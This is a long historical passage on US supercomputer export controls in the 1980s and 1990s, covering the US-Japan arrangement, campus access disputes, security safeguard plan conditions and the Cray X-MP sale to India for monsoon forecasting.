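The arrangement with Japan mattered so much in the debate about American campuses because of the last objection to indirect access. If a Soviet physicist could use a Cray at Princeton under supervision, a university in Stockholm or Zurich could reasonably ask why its own visitors could not, and Japan could ask the same on behalf of its customers. The working group concluded that if indirect access were readily available in the United States, it would be "impossible to continue to impose full restrictions" on American sales abroad.

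Only the Energy Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy still opposed a strict ban on the government's own computers. Their representatives said that nobody had briefed them on the threat. Japan had adopted the same restriction under an agreement that, according to the minutes, Energy had actively helped to design and negotiate. The National Security Agency offered them a briefing. They were also due to receive one at Los Alamos the following week, and Schneider agreed to wait until then.

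The NSF got much of what it wanted. The committee decided to treat the NSF's centers like private computers, which exempted them for the time being from the strict rule proposed for government machines. It postponed the NSF's question of whether Chinese nationals should count as proscribed. It also set no final policy for universities. A team led by the State Department would visit several campuses and present the "no access" rule as a starting point for discussion.

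### The trouble with remote terminals

In the meantime, the working group wanted universities and companies to adopt some minimum precautions voluntarily. These included passwords, separate categories of access, and physical security for the computer and every terminal connected to it. The NSF accepted all of them except physical security for remote terminals, which it called impracticable because there were so many of them.

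Most people who used a supercomputer at another institution never saw the machine, because they sent it programs from a terminal in their own department over a telephone line or a research network. By late 1985, according to Physics Today, scientists with federal grants could reach supercomputers through networks such as ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and MFENET, which served fusion researchers. A center could lock its own building but could not control who entered a remote user's office. A password identified only the account, so the center had to trust that the right person was using it.

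The NSF suggested strengthening security in the front-end computers instead. These ordinary machines received programs from users and passed them to the supercomputer, so every remote user had to go through one. That made them a sensible place to check users, although the checks could not detect whether a student had borrowed a professor's password. The committee adopted the other precautions and asked the working group to think again about terminals.

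### The arguments over foreign users

Stephen Bryen, the Defense Department official in charge of controlling technology exports, argued that letting someone use a supercomputer amounted to exporting it. If the United States refused to sell the machines to the Soviet bloc but let its citizens use them on American soil, he told Sanger, it had lost the whole battle. The intelligence agencies worried that visitors might work on weapons or break American codes, and they thought visiting researchers would gain experience that Soviet computing lacked. Supervision could do little about this last concern, because scientists could learn to program a vector machine just as well on civilian problems, such as modeling a comet, as on weapons work.

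The universities objected mainly on principle. The centers did no classified work, and administrators did not want to police their own scholars. The universities also had reason to feel misled. *Curb on Campus Computers*, a newspaper analysis from August 1985, reported that the Defense Department had tried to calm academics late the previous year by saying it would intervene only to protect classified or potentially classified research. In November the council of the American Physical Society called the proposed restriction "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom" and urged resistance. John Connolly, who directed the NSF's supercomputing office, reported fears that the government would next bar foreigners from other facilities, such as the particle accelerators at Fermilab.

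Critics also doubted that a campus ban would achieve anything, because foreigners could use supercomputers elsewhere. They could rent time on commercial machines, such as the Cray X-MP that Digital Productions, a Hollywood company, leased out when it was not making film graphics. An Eastern European scientist was using a Cray-1 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research for work on comets. Access to these other machines was a good argument against a rule for universities alone, but it also supported a broader rule. Arthur Kusinski, an NSF lawyer, thought that officials exaggerated the danger but still called commercial leasing a loophole that any policy would have to close.

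Connolly tried to find out how many people a ban would affect. He had 700 principal investigators (the scientists in charge of research projects) checked against State Department records, and two were identified as Czech citizens. He concluded that it made no sense to risk a valuable program over at most 1 percent of its users. The working group had also expected the number to be small, but had argued for the ban because few people would suffer from it. The check left out graduate students and short-term visitors, who were probably more likely than established investigators to come from the Soviet bloc.

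In September 1985 the NSF's director, Erich Bloch, proposed these safeguards to Schneider as an alternative. The centers would keep their supercomputers in locked rooms under 24-hour watch. Only the computer contractors would hold the maintenance manuals, which could help someone copy the machine's design. Every user would need an identification number and password. The centers would record each person's computing time to the millisecond and give the NSF a list of users, which intelligence agencies could see. Soviet-bloc students could do small calculations for their courses under faculty supervision.

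Washington expected much the same precautions of foreign buyers, but it also required them to bar proscribed nationals, whereas Bloch proposed the precautions in place of a ban. He conceded that the main risk was an authorized user doing unauthorized work. But he argued that anyone who used more computing time than their results justified would attract attention, because time was scarce and other scientists reviewed most requests for it. This would probably have caught a long weapons calculation, but it would have been less effective against short ones, or against someone whose legitimate project needed a lot of time. Bryen had "serious doubts" that the government could administer exceptions at all.

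The strongest diplomatic argument against Bloch's plan was that it would undermine the ban that Washington and Tokyo imposed on their customers. The universities could not properly answer this argument because the government had classified the arrangement. The public debate was mostly about spies and academic freedom.

### How the campus dispute ended

In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another* reported that the government had "apparently won its battle" to restrict Soviet-bloc scholars at the university centers, which by then numbered five. In May, *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986) reported that the Pentagon had recently ruled that Soviet scientists should not use supercomputers in the United States.

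This is weak evidence for a national policy. Officials had been drafting a directive for President Reagan in July 1985, but neither article mentions that he signed one or explains who would enforce the restriction. The Pentagon could decide who used its own computers, and the centers that had promised to follow national policy could be held to that promise. It is less clear what authority anyone had over a private company that rented out its machine. Kusinski had said that where no federal money was involved, the federal government could do little except deny or limit visas.

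The editorial argued that if a particular scholar was dangerous, the government should refuse the visa rather than admit the person and then ask a university to guard against them. This was close to the first option in the secret papers, which favored visa controls partly because they would spare universities the work of enforcement. But the editorial called for officials to judge individuals, while the arrangement with Japan excluded whole nationalities.

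### The 1991 revision

By 1990, changes in politics and the market had made the arrangement outdated. The Cold War was ending, new computers were appearing faster than officials could add them to a list, and several European companies, which had no obligation to follow the rules, seemed ready to start making supercomputers. In November 1990, President Bush called for better multilateral controls. American and Japanese officials renegotiated the arrangement between March and June 1991, and Fitzwater announced the result on June 7. He called the talks "consultations" about procedures that the two countries had applied "in recent years", which indirectly acknowledged the arrangement in public.

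The new version based safeguards on the risk each buyer posed. Sales to countries of security or proliferation concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, required strict safeguards, and the United States and Japan would consult each other before each sale. Procedures became simpler for many friendly countries. This eased a large part of the trade, because most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan. The United States also promised to publish the details, including the common threshold that replaced the list of named machines.

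The agreement tightened controls for some buyers and eased licensing for others, and newspapers drew opposite conclusions from the announcement. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* reported that the two countries had agreed to tighten controls, with new restrictions including constant monitoring and inspection of programs. The Wall Street Journal reported in a headline, which Goodman and colleagues cite, that the two countries would ease the licensing burden.

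Prior consultation addressed the weakness that the Indian order had exposed. According to Goodman and colleagues, each country had 30 days to review the other's license applications. A government that suspected its partner of offering easier terms could now raise the matter before the sale. But neither Fitzwater's statement nor Goodman and colleagues' account mentions a right to block a sale. In COCOM, by contrast, one member could stop another's export to a communist country.

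The 1991 revision also shifted the arrangement's purpose toward nonproliferation. India could have met the original condition by keeping visitors from proscribed countries away from its computer. After 1991, India's own nuclear activities were a reason for strict safeguards. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the 1984 agreement as the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputer exports explicitly for nonproliferation, but that description fits the 1991 version better.

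The United States and Japan hoped to bring European countries with new manufacturers into the agreement, because a rule between two suppliers works only as long as there are no others. Apparently, either the attempt failed or the European industry never grew large enough to make it necessary. In November 1995, Goodman and colleagues still listed only the United States and Japan as "supplier states", which could export to each other without controls.

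### Disputes over the threshold

Because the two countries shared a threshold, neither could relax its controls without consulting the other. Accounts differ on why the increase agreed in December 1993 stopped at 1,500 Mtops, short of the 2,000 that the Clinton administration wanted. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the United States acted unilaterally and that Japan protested and would accept only part of the increase. Johnston credits the lower limit to lobbying by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Both pressures may have mattered, but Japan's resistance is the better explanation, because Washington probably would not have kept seeking the higher figure afterwards if the agency had won the argument at home.

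Odessey (1995), in *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead*, reported that American industry officials accused Japan of delaying a further increase to shield its manufacturers from more competitive American companies. In the 1980s American companies had had the opposite worry, that Japan would undercut them by controlling exports too loosely. Concern about proliferation could also explain Japan's position, particularly as the proposed change would have made it easier for China to buy fast computers.

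In early 1995, an interagency group ordered a study of the arrangement to prepare for the next round of talks with Japan later that year. The Stanford report by Goodman and colleagues contributed to that study. According to the Yomiuri Shimbun article, a Japanese delegation came to Washington in early August before the Americans had agreed on a position, and officials told the visitors to "stay tuned".

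The same article quoted a July State Department memo that proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted a suitable threshold. According to the memo, there might be no point in continuing if the limit rose so high that the United States had "a near monopoly" on the machines above it. The agreement's original purpose was to give the two suppliers a common rule for computers that both could sell. If only American companies made the computers still under control, Washington could set the conditions alone, and no Japanese company could win an order by offering easier ones.

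### How the arrangement ended

President Clinton announced the new American policy in October 1995. On December 4 William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told reporters that the discussions with Japan had been "successfully concluded", that the United States would go ahead, and that there would be no formal announcement. Officials declined to tell Odessey whether Japan had accepted a rewritten agreement or the two governments had resolved the matter another way.

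Later sources leave it unclear whether the arrangement survived. In its catalog entry for the study by Goodman and colleagues, Georgia Tech credits the work with helping to shape a "renegotiated bilateral treaty" with Japan, which suggests that the arrangement continued in a new form. However, McLoughlin and Fergusson list no modification after 1994. In practice the old system ended in January 1996, when Commerce removed the supercomputer definition from its regulations, including the threshold the two countries had shared.

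Japan and the United States both joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced COCOM in July 1996 and covered fast computers among many other goods. The United States had favored consultation before shipments during the negotiations, but the members agreed only to report sensitive sales twice a year and refusals within 60 days. Each member kept the final decision on its own exports. One member could therefore sell a computer that another had just refused to supply, the kind of competition that the U.S.-Japan agreement was meant to prevent.

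## What did a security safeguard plan require?

In a security safeguard plan, the buyer of an American supercomputer agreed to guard the machine, admit only approved users and programs, and let others check that it was doing so. The fullest list of conditions, in the Bureau of Export Administration's rule of January 1996, has 36 numbered items, several with many parts. Officials chose from the list for each sale, so probably few buyers faced every condition.

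### How a plan came about

If the reviewing agencies were willing to allow the sale with safeguards, Commerce told the exporter which conditions it would attach. The exporter then had to submit a plan in which the buyer agreed to carry out those conditions. The buyer signed the plan, and the export control authority in the buyer's country certified it. In later years, the buyer copied a standard text onto its own letterhead, as the *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* instructed.

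In theory, American officials could do all this without meeting the buyer, but in sensitive cases governments negotiated the conditions directly. The Christian Science Monitor reported that American and Indian negotiators took a year to reach a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986.

The 1996 rule prescribed the wording of the foreign government's certificate. In it, a government agency certified that the buyer "has declared" that it would use the computer only for the purposes in its end-use statement and would follow the safeguards. The agency also promised to tell the United States about any evidence of changes, such as a new owner, that could affect the safeguards. Read literally, the certificate did not guarantee the buyer's conduct. If the buyer was a state weather service or a public university, one part of a government was certifying what another part had declared. Commerce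 could ask for further assurances in particular cases.

### Which conditions are on record for which years

The list of 36 comes from the end of the period. Eight months earlier, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulation; Simplification of Export Administration Regulations* (1995) proposed to rewrite all the export rules in plainer language. It contained 34 of the conditions in almost the same words. The evidence for earlier years is much less detailed:

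| Date | Conditions on record | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | No access for nationals of proscribed countries | State Department |
| June 1991 | "Strict safeguards" for countries of concern, with details to follow | Fitzwater |
| Early 1990s | Restricted access, controlled passwords, approved programs only, no networks or remote terminals, daily inspection of logs, records of how each program ran | Goodman and colleagues |
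| May 1995 | 34 conditions, as a proposal | Bureau of Export Administration |
| January 1996 | 36 conditions, in force | Bureau of Export Administration |

The entry for the early 1990s describes section 776.11, the supercomputer section of the export regulations. Most of the 34 conditions probably came from that section, since the 1995 proposal was mainly meant to clarify and reorganize existing rules. Some may have been newer, because in February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration announced that it would revise the safeguards for certain countries after further talks with Japan.

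The ban on proscribed nationals is the only condition on record for every sale in the 1980s. Some buyers accepted further conditions. The United States sold India a Cray X-MP under strict conditions and kept it under direct American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). Officials likely worked out many of the later conditions in sales like this one and then wrote them into the regulations.

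### How strict a plan each country got

The 1995 proposal sorted buyers by country. Japan and Canada needed no license at all. For the others, it set out four levels of treatment:

| Treatment | Examples | What the buyer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum conditions | Britain, France, Germany, Australia | Three conditions |
| Level 1 plan | Sweden, South Korea, Mexico | Nine safeguards |
| Level 2 plan | Poland, Egypt, Taiwan, countries of nuclear concern | A selection from the 34 conditions |
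| General refusal | China, Cuba, Libya | Level 2 conditions, if Washington approved the sale at all |

The three minimum conditions were a secure shipment, no resale or transfer without American permission, and no access for "restricted nationals", the category that succeeded COCOM's proscribed nationals. A Level 1 buyer also had to protect the building, issue passwords, avoid network links with restricted nationals and monitor how people used the machine. It could do all of this with its own staff, since only Level 2 involved the manufacturer's employees, outside auditors and inspectors. Officials decided case by case for countries on none of these lists.

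Within Level 2, a buyer with a single purpose, such as oil exploration, would generally face fewer safeguards than a buyer with many, such as a university, where misuse was harder to spot.

Level 1 and Level 2 buyers also had to stay out of certain activities, including work on nuclear explosives, missiles that could carry them, and chemical or biological weapons. The proposal barred the buying organization from being "involved in activities related to" such work, even if that work did not use the supercomputer. A university could therefore break the terms through a project in another department.

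### Guarding the computer and choosing its users

The exporter was responsible for preventing theft of the computer during shipment. It had to use the most secure route possible and have the computer escorted or monitored. It could not use ports or other facilities in countries that the US government listed as supporters of terrorism. It could ship only software that served the approved uses.

The buyer had to keep the computer in one secure building and post security personnel there. They controlled entry to the machine room, the operators' consoles and the storage areas for sensitive material, and admitted only the few people needed to run the system. They also had to arrange round-the-clock supervision. The buyer could not sell the computer, move it elsewhere in the country, or change its users or uses without written permission from Commerce.

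The buyer or its government chose the security personnel, so the people guarding the computer worked for the side that might misuse it. The plan therefore also required representatives of the exporter, who worked at the site or stayed readily available, to guide the security personnel. These representatives had to be present when the staff opened accounts, assigned passwords, took samples of users' data or generated the daily logs. One of the two conditions that appeared only in 1996 let the U.S. government require the exporter's own staff to help manage, operate and safeguard the computer for a specified period.

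Every user needed a password. The exporter installed the password system, and only the exporter's representatives learned how to alter it. The security personnel changed each user's password frequently and at unpredictable intervals, which limited how long a stolen one would work. They could refuse anyone a password and had to refuse people whose work did not fit the license. A user who misused a password lost access to the computer.

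Restricted nationals could not have passwords, enter the building or use the machine remotely without the Commerce Department's permission. Nobody could run work for them either, so a visiting scientist could not give a program to a local colleague to run.

The definition of a restricted national narrowed considerably in a few months. The 1995 proposal covered citizens of every country to which the United States generally refused supercomputers, including China, unless they had legally settled in the United States, Japan or one of ten close allies. It also covered citizens of Level 2 countries who were involved in the prohibited activities. The 1996 rule restricted only nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. A Chinese physicist whom the proposal would have barred from using a Cray in Warsaw could therefore use it under the 1996 rule, if the license permitted the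 work.

### Development mode and production mode

The most technical conditions dealt with the programs run on the computer. Its operating system had to label every job as either development or production, and the two kinds had different privileges.

In development mode, users could write, change, compile (translate into machine instructions) and test programs. Security personnel first checked that the project matched an approved use, and they could inspect the programs at any time. The center also limited the computing resources available in this mode, and the exporter's representatives had to be present when it set the limits. Without these limits, someone could have run a complete weapons simulation while claiming to test a program.

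In production mode, users had the computer's full power but could not alter programs or use any tool that could alter them. Before a program could run in this mode, the security personnel and the exporter's representatives both had to certify that it served an approved use. The system then protected the program against changes. If its author wanted to correct or improve it, the security personnel had to approve the new version while the exporter's representatives watched.

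As a result, only programs that someone had examined could use the whole machine. But certification did not cover a program's input, so a program certified to compute airflow around an aircraft could also compute it around a missile. Other conditions partly addressed this problem. Security personnel randomly sampled users' data, and they could stop a running job and examine its output.

The rule did not specify how to check that a program was what its author claimed. The examiners could read the source code, the version that programmers write, but scientific programs can run to many thousands of lines. They would also have needed to know the science to tell an innocent equation from a suspicious one.

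### Logs and job profiles

In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman and colleagues divided the safeguards into "hard" controls, which make misuse difficult, and "soft" controls, which detect it afterwards. The hard controls included locks, passwords and certification, and the main soft controls were the computer's own records.

The operating system kept a detailed log of all use and a separate log of security events. The usage log had to include at least the users' names, the dates and times of their sessions, and the amount of computer time they used. A third log listed who was allowed to use the machine, for which project and for what purpose. Security personnel inspected the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year.

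For each production job, the system also recorded how the program behaved while it ran, so the center could build a statistical profile. The rule did not specify which characteristics to record, but processor time, memory and the amount of data read and written are obvious candidates. A forecasting program that runs every morning uses about the same amount of each. If a program running under the same name suddenly took three times as long and produced hardly any maps, comparing the run with the profile would show that something had changed.

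The license could also cap the buyer's monthly processor time, and any request above the cap had to go to Commerce. A cap close to what the approved work needed would have left little time for a large hidden project.

Goodman and colleagues thought logs were very useful for showing in general how people used a system, but could not identify the larger problem a program was solving. Two programs with similar equations may leave similar traces. The plan therefore also let inspectors examine the programs and data.

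### Terminals and networks

The export conditions on remote terminals were much stricter than the voluntary precautions officials had proposed to American universities in 1985. A foreign buyer generally could not have terminals outside the computer center unless Commerce authorized them, and could not connect the machine to outside computers without permission.

If Commerce allowed a remote terminal, its location had to be as secure as the computer center. The terminal connected over a dedicated line, through a device that controlled access to the network, and could use only minimal processor time, memory and other resources. Security personnel had to check the user's password and identity before allowing access to the computer. If the user was in another building, they could probably confirm identity only by telephoning or posting a guard there.

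Data from outside also had to pass through a separate processor or the access-control device, where staff could examine it before it reached the supercomputer. Terminals elsewhere in the same compound were exempt from this screening. The requirement resembles the NSF's 1985 suggestion to put the security in the front-end computers, but the foreign buyer had to secure the terminals as well as the front end.

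Weather services must have found these conditions awkward, because every forecast starts with observations from many places, including other countries. The plan also prohibited "conscious or direct ties" to networks run by restricted nationals. Taken literally, that ban could have covered a weather network in Cuba or Iran.

The other condition new in 1996 made an exception for the exporter, which would have its own electronic connection to the computer if the American government required it. The company could use this link to diagnose faults, watch work in progress and audit every job, and could collect the logs and job profiles from its home office. Goodman and colleagues had earlier proposed that computers send such records automatically to monitors elsewhere, as a less intrusive check. A remote link could also replace the exporter's staff on site. Because the link opened a new route into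 a machine that the other conditions tried to isolate, the rule allowed only the exporter's people to use it and required protection against tampering.

### What the exporter kept, and what it could withhold

Several conditions kept the buyer dependent on the manufacturer. One was that only the exporter's representatives could see or change the operating system's source code. The operating system produced the logs, separated the two modes and enforced the passwords, so a buyer who could rewrite it could have disabled most of the other safeguards unnoticed.

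The exporter also did all the maintenance. It kept as few spare parts as possible at the site, in an area that only its representatives could enter, and accounted for each one. A large stock would have let the buyer repair the computer after a dispute, or study the parts to learn how to make them. The exporter was not allowed to send the buyer any technology for developing or producing the system.

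If the buyer suspected a violation, it had to tell the exporter and its own government immediately, and the exporter had to tell Commerce. A violation could lead Commerce to suspend or end the license, block unshipped spare parts, and refuse the licenses legally required to send more. The exporter's representatives could also deny the buyer software changes and repairs, since nobody else had the source code or the right to do the maintenance.

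This was a considerable threat in the 1980s, when a supercomputer could not run for long without its maker's support. But it worked slowly, because the rule did not provide for switching the computer off remotely or taking it back. A buyer willing to lose the machine eventually could keep using it until something broke, which might be long enough to finish a particular calculation.

The system also relied on the exporter to report its own customer. The company's representatives had strong reasons to avoid a scandal, but also some reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy another computer. The company itself faced penalties under export law, which presumably pushed it toward reporting.

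Goodman and colleagues thought the controls should offer rewards as well as penalties. With Russian buyers in mind, they proposed that an installation start small and earn more processors, memory or software, or a wider range of approved work, for each year without a violation. The buyer would then have something to lose besides its existing machine. They also argued that total control from outside gave a buyer no chance to show it could be trusted. The list of 36 conditions contained no such rewards, although a buyer could always apply for a new license.

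### Committees, audits and inspections

Three bodies ran a fully supervised site. A Steering Committee of the buyer's own nationals oversaw the site's management. The buyer or its government selected the Security Staff, who carried out the safeguards. A Technical Consultative Committee consisted of experts from the buyer's country and the exporting company, including at least one employee of the exporter. It approved every account, kept the list of users and advised the other two bodies.

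A university or other buyer that used the computer for many purposes also needed a peer review group, with an expert from each department or field that used it. The group reviewed every request for computer time and recommended which projects and users to accept. It also set limits on each project's use and compared the results with what the project was supposed to do. A physicist in the group might be able to judge a physics program that a guard could not. But the reviewers were colleagues of the people they reviewed, and their institution had an interest in keeping the computer.

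Several groups checked the site at different intervals:

| Check | Who did it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of usage logs | Security personnel | Daily |
| Report on computer use and safeguards | Security personnel and exporter's representatives | Monthly |
| Report on jobs that exceeded their limits | Peer review group | Monthly |
| Audit of computer use and safeguards | Independent consultant | Quarterly |
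| Audit of buildings, procedures and technical controls | Security Staff | Yearly |
| Inspection at short notice | U.S. government or exporting company | At least yearly |

Both governments had to approve the consultant, and the buyer paid the consultant's fees. The 1995 proposal defined an independent consultant as a private firm in the buyer's country with experience in auditing computer systems and no ties to the buyer or that country's government. In a small country with a single supercomputer, a firm that met this description and also understood the programs may have been hard to find.

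The yearly inspection was the most thorough check, and the only regular one in which American officials could enter the building. Inspectors could examine programs, input and results, compare the logs with the license, and review the list of users. They could also ask at other times where the computer was and how it was being used.

Even so, the inspectors could see only files that were on the system when they arrived or that security personnel had already sampled and stored. If a user ran a forbidden program in March and deleted it, and nobody had taken a sample, an inspector in October would have only the log entry and perhaps a profile. The center had to keep its logs for only a year, so if an inspection came late, the center could legally have destroyed some logs from the period under review.

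### A storm forecast, from request to audit

Suppose a meteorologist at a foreign university has written a new program for forecasting coastal storms. She expects to need 20 hours of processor time a month on the university's Cray, and the license imposes every condition on the list.

| Step | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | She describes the project. Her colleagues in the peer review group recommend it and set limits on its use of the computer. | The Security Staff or the Technical Consultative Committee, and in practice the peer review group |
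| Computer time | If her 20 hours would exceed the monthly allowance in the license, the university must ask Washington. | The Commerce Department |
| Account | The security personnel check who she is and give her a password while the exporter's representative watches. | The security personnel, or the committee that approves accounts |
| Data | Weather observations from outside pass through a separate processor. | The security personnel |
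| Development | She tests the program on a small stretch of coast, using limited resources. | The security personnel, who can inspect the program or suspend the test |
| Certification | The examiners confirm that the program forecasts weather, and the system locks it. | The security personnel or the exporter's representatives |
| Production | The program runs at full power, and the system records its behavior. | The security personnel, who can halt it and inspect the output |
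| Correction | She finds an error in her rainfall formula and submits a new version. | The security personnel, with guidance from the exporter's representatives |
| Review | The program appears in the logs, the monthly reports, the quarterly audit and perhaps the yearly inspection. | Nobody can stop a finished job, but the security personnel can cancel her password and Commerce can suspend the license |

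The exporter's representatives have a clear veto only at certification. At most other steps they guide or watch the buyer's staff, though they can report what they see. American officials normally take part only at the beginning, through the license, and at the end, through inspections.

The burden depends heavily on the kind of work. A national weather service that runs the same certified program twice a day would seldom need approval after the first month. The meteorologist in this example may change her program every week, and each new version needs approval before she can run it at full scale. The rule set no deadline for the examiners. If they took three days over each version, she could test fewer than two a week, even with plenty of computer time left.

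### The lighter set for banks, insurers and similar firms

Some large computers did nothing scientific. The 1996 rule made buyers "usually" eligible for a reduced set of conditions if they dedicated the machine entirely to one or more of six commercial uses:

- financial services, such as banking and stock exchanges
- insurance
- reservation systems
- point-of-sale systems, which process purchases in shops
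- mailing lists for marketing
- inventory control for retailers and wholesalers

The rule did not list the reduced set of safeguards, so Commerce could decide it for each license. It did specify that commercial buyers only had to prevent restricted nationals from programming the computer, while other buyers had to keep them away from it altogether. An airline could let an Iranian customer book a seat through its reservation system, and a bank could let a Syrian clerk look up an account, as long as neither could write and run a program. The distinction was sensible because someone limited to these tasks could not use the computer to simulate a warhead.

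The word "solely" in the rule excluded mixed use. A bank that rented its spare computer time to an engineering firm would no longer qualify. The 1995 proposal had used the slightly more cautious wording that such buyers "may be eligible", and had limited the concession to the countries on its first three levels.

### The government's estimate of the paperwork

The Bureau of Export Administration estimated how long the 1996 rule's paperwork would take, as American law requires when a new rule demands records. It estimated an average of five minutes for each usage or authorization log and 30 minutes for each monthly report. It allowed two minutes for the exporter's record of a sale. The estimates included time to read the instructions and gather the information.

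One usage log a day and one report a month would have taken a center about 36 hours a year. That seems low for monthly reports on an entire computer center, though the computer itself would have produced most of the data.

The estimate also omits nearly all the work of a strict plan, because it covers only record-keeping. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, about 240 times as long as the paperwork. The estimate also leaves out the exporter's representatives, the consultant's fees, the secure building, the hours experts spent reading programs and sitting on committees, and the time scientists lost waiting for approval.

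## Why did India receive one Cray and lose another?

India bought a Cray X-MP to forecast the monsoon, and the machine went into service in New Delhi in March 1989. Cray built a second X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but it never left the factory in Wisconsin. India's record was much the same in both cases. It had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and relied on the Soviet Union as its chief arms supplier. The sales differed mainly in their buyers. The weather service ran one program, which an inspector could easily recognize, while the institute wanted a computer for its whole faculty, some of whom did rocket research. The first sale also had the personal support of President Reagan and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, while the second stalled between agencies in Washington.

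### A computer for the monsoon

Most farming on the subcontinent depends on the summer monsoon, and Indian scientists wanted to forecast it four to ten days ahead. They planned to feed thousands of observations from around the world into a model of the atmosphere. According to the Christian Science Monitor, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. On those machines, more than six of the ten days would pass before the forecast was ready.

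India made its request as its relations with the United States were improving. According to a minister's written answer in the Rajya Sabha (1985), the upper house of India's Parliament, the two governments concluded a memorandum on technology transfer in November 1984 and settled the procedures in May 1985. India began looking for a supercomputer at about the same time, and its officials called the sale a test of whether the Americans were serious about the memorandum.

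India wanted at least two current-model computers and preferred an X-MP with two processors. Some American officials were more willing to sell something older, but N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, said India would not pick up what the Americans were throwing away.

Officials in Washington worried that the Soviet Union would get hold of the technology. Some also feared that India would use the machine for military work, possibly against Pakistan, an American ally. The State Department wanted better relations with India, but many in the Pentagon opposed the sale.

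### From deadlock to a tentative accord

The United States and India spent most of 1986 arguing about security. American negotiators wanted Americans to operate the computer and to be able to inspect it without notice. India replied that this would infringe its sovereignty. During the deadlock, India showed interest in a Japanese machine, which led the United States and Japan to agree on ground rules for the competition.

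In December, negotiators in New Delhi initialed a set of agreements on safeguards, though neither team was sure of support at home. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that both sides had conceded more than their instructions allowed and had then gone back to consult their governments.

Reagan told Gandhi in a letter that his government had reviewed the New Delhi agreements and found them a "satisfactory base" for exporting a supercomputer (National Security Archive, 1987). He also offered American technology for the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter that India was developing. Ambassador John Gunther Dean delivered the letter on March 25, 1987.

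The letter did not specify which computer India could have. Two days later, Reuters reported on a New York Times story that Washington would offer a less powerful model than India had requested. An Indian official complained that if this was true, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". The American embassy would say only that the computer was powerful and relevant to India's needs. The Indian official expected an announcement within two weeks, but it took more than six months.

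### The smaller model

India and the United States signed two agreements on October 9, 1987, eleven days before Gandhi was due to visit Washington. One covered the sale and the other set guidelines for future computer exports to India, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India had asked for an X-MP/24 but would receive an X-MP/14, for $20 million. The first digit in these names is the number of processors and the second is the memory size in millions of words, so India was getting one processor instead of two.

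The newspaper was not quite right to call the deal the first American sale of such a computer to a non-Western country, because the same article named the Arabian-American Oil Company among the earlier buyers of the X-MP/14. But selling one to a government so close to Moscow was new. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gandhi visit helps to deepen India's ties with the US* listed the sale among the results of the prime minister's trip, along with research projects and cooperation against drug trafficking.

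In India, a member of the Rajya Sabha asked why the country was buying an inferior computer. K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, acknowledged in a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (1987) on November 12 that Washington would not release the X-MP/24. But he said that the X-MP/14 met India's needs, contained "exactly the same technology" and used identical processors, although its capacity was lower. He added that the two governments would consult regularly so that American exports kept pace with advances in technology and with India's abilities.

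Singh was right about the hardware. The Reuters report in March had described the offer as "generations inferior" to what India wanted, which does not match an X-MP/14. Either the description was exaggerated or Washington later improved its offer. By the method in the later American rules, one early X-MP processor rates about 316 Mtops and two rate about 605, so India got slightly more than half the rated performance it had asked for.

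This makes the American decision hard to explain as protection for Cray's technology. Anyone who wanted to study an X-MP processor could learn as much from one as from two. The smaller model only modestly limited how much India could compute. A weapons calculation that took one night on the X-MP/24 would take about two on the X-MP/14. Substituting the smaller model probably did more to settle the argument in Washington than to hinder Indian weapons design.

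Gandhi had been less definite than his minister about whether the machine met India's needs. His October reply to Reagan, also in the National Security Archive's collection (1987), confirmed that India would buy the model on offer, but he hoped that it would be "upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements".

### Delivery and first use

Despite the political agreement, India had not yet bought the computer by March 1988. That month Chitta Basu, a member of the Rajya Sabha (1988), asked there whether it had arrived and whether the Americans had attached conditions to the sale. According to a later answer in the Rajya Sabha, the Department of Science and Technology signed the purchase contract with Cray Research on May 5. On the same day, it signed an agreement for system software and hardware maintenance, which kept the Indian center dependent on the manufacturer.

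The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF), which dedicated it to the nation on March 25, 1989. India had been seeking a supercomputer for about four years. Gandhi did not get the quick upgrade he wanted. The center's own history of its computers lists the next expansion in 2001, when it bought another Cray.

The best description of the computer's early use comes from Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control. In a Wisconsin Academy Review article, he attacked the pending exports to Brazil, Israel and India, but he made an exception for the weather Cray because the Indian weather service operated it and ran only a single program.

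### What the monitoring terms were

The safeguards negotiated in 1986 were secret, and neither Reagan's letter nor Singh's answer describes them. Other accounts differ about how closely Americans watched the machine. JTA's *U.S. Refusing to Allow Sales of Supercomputers to Israel*, a news agency report from about 1990, gives the impression that Washington simply trusted India's promise. *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them* (Siddhartha, 1996), a set of slides for Indian manufacturers, describes American officials supervising on site.

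| Account | Date | Terms it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Science Monitor | December 1986 | Washington reportedly no longer insists on American operators or surprise inspections |
| JTA | About 1990 | India gives assurances that it will study only the monsoon and other weather |
| Wisconsin Academy Review | Winter 1990–91 | A security plan, with Indian operators, one program and one kind of data |
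| Siddhartha | January 1996 | Only "non-nuclear" use, with American officials checking at the site |
| Martin and Raghuram | October 1996 | Strict conditions, with the computer under direct American security until 1994 |

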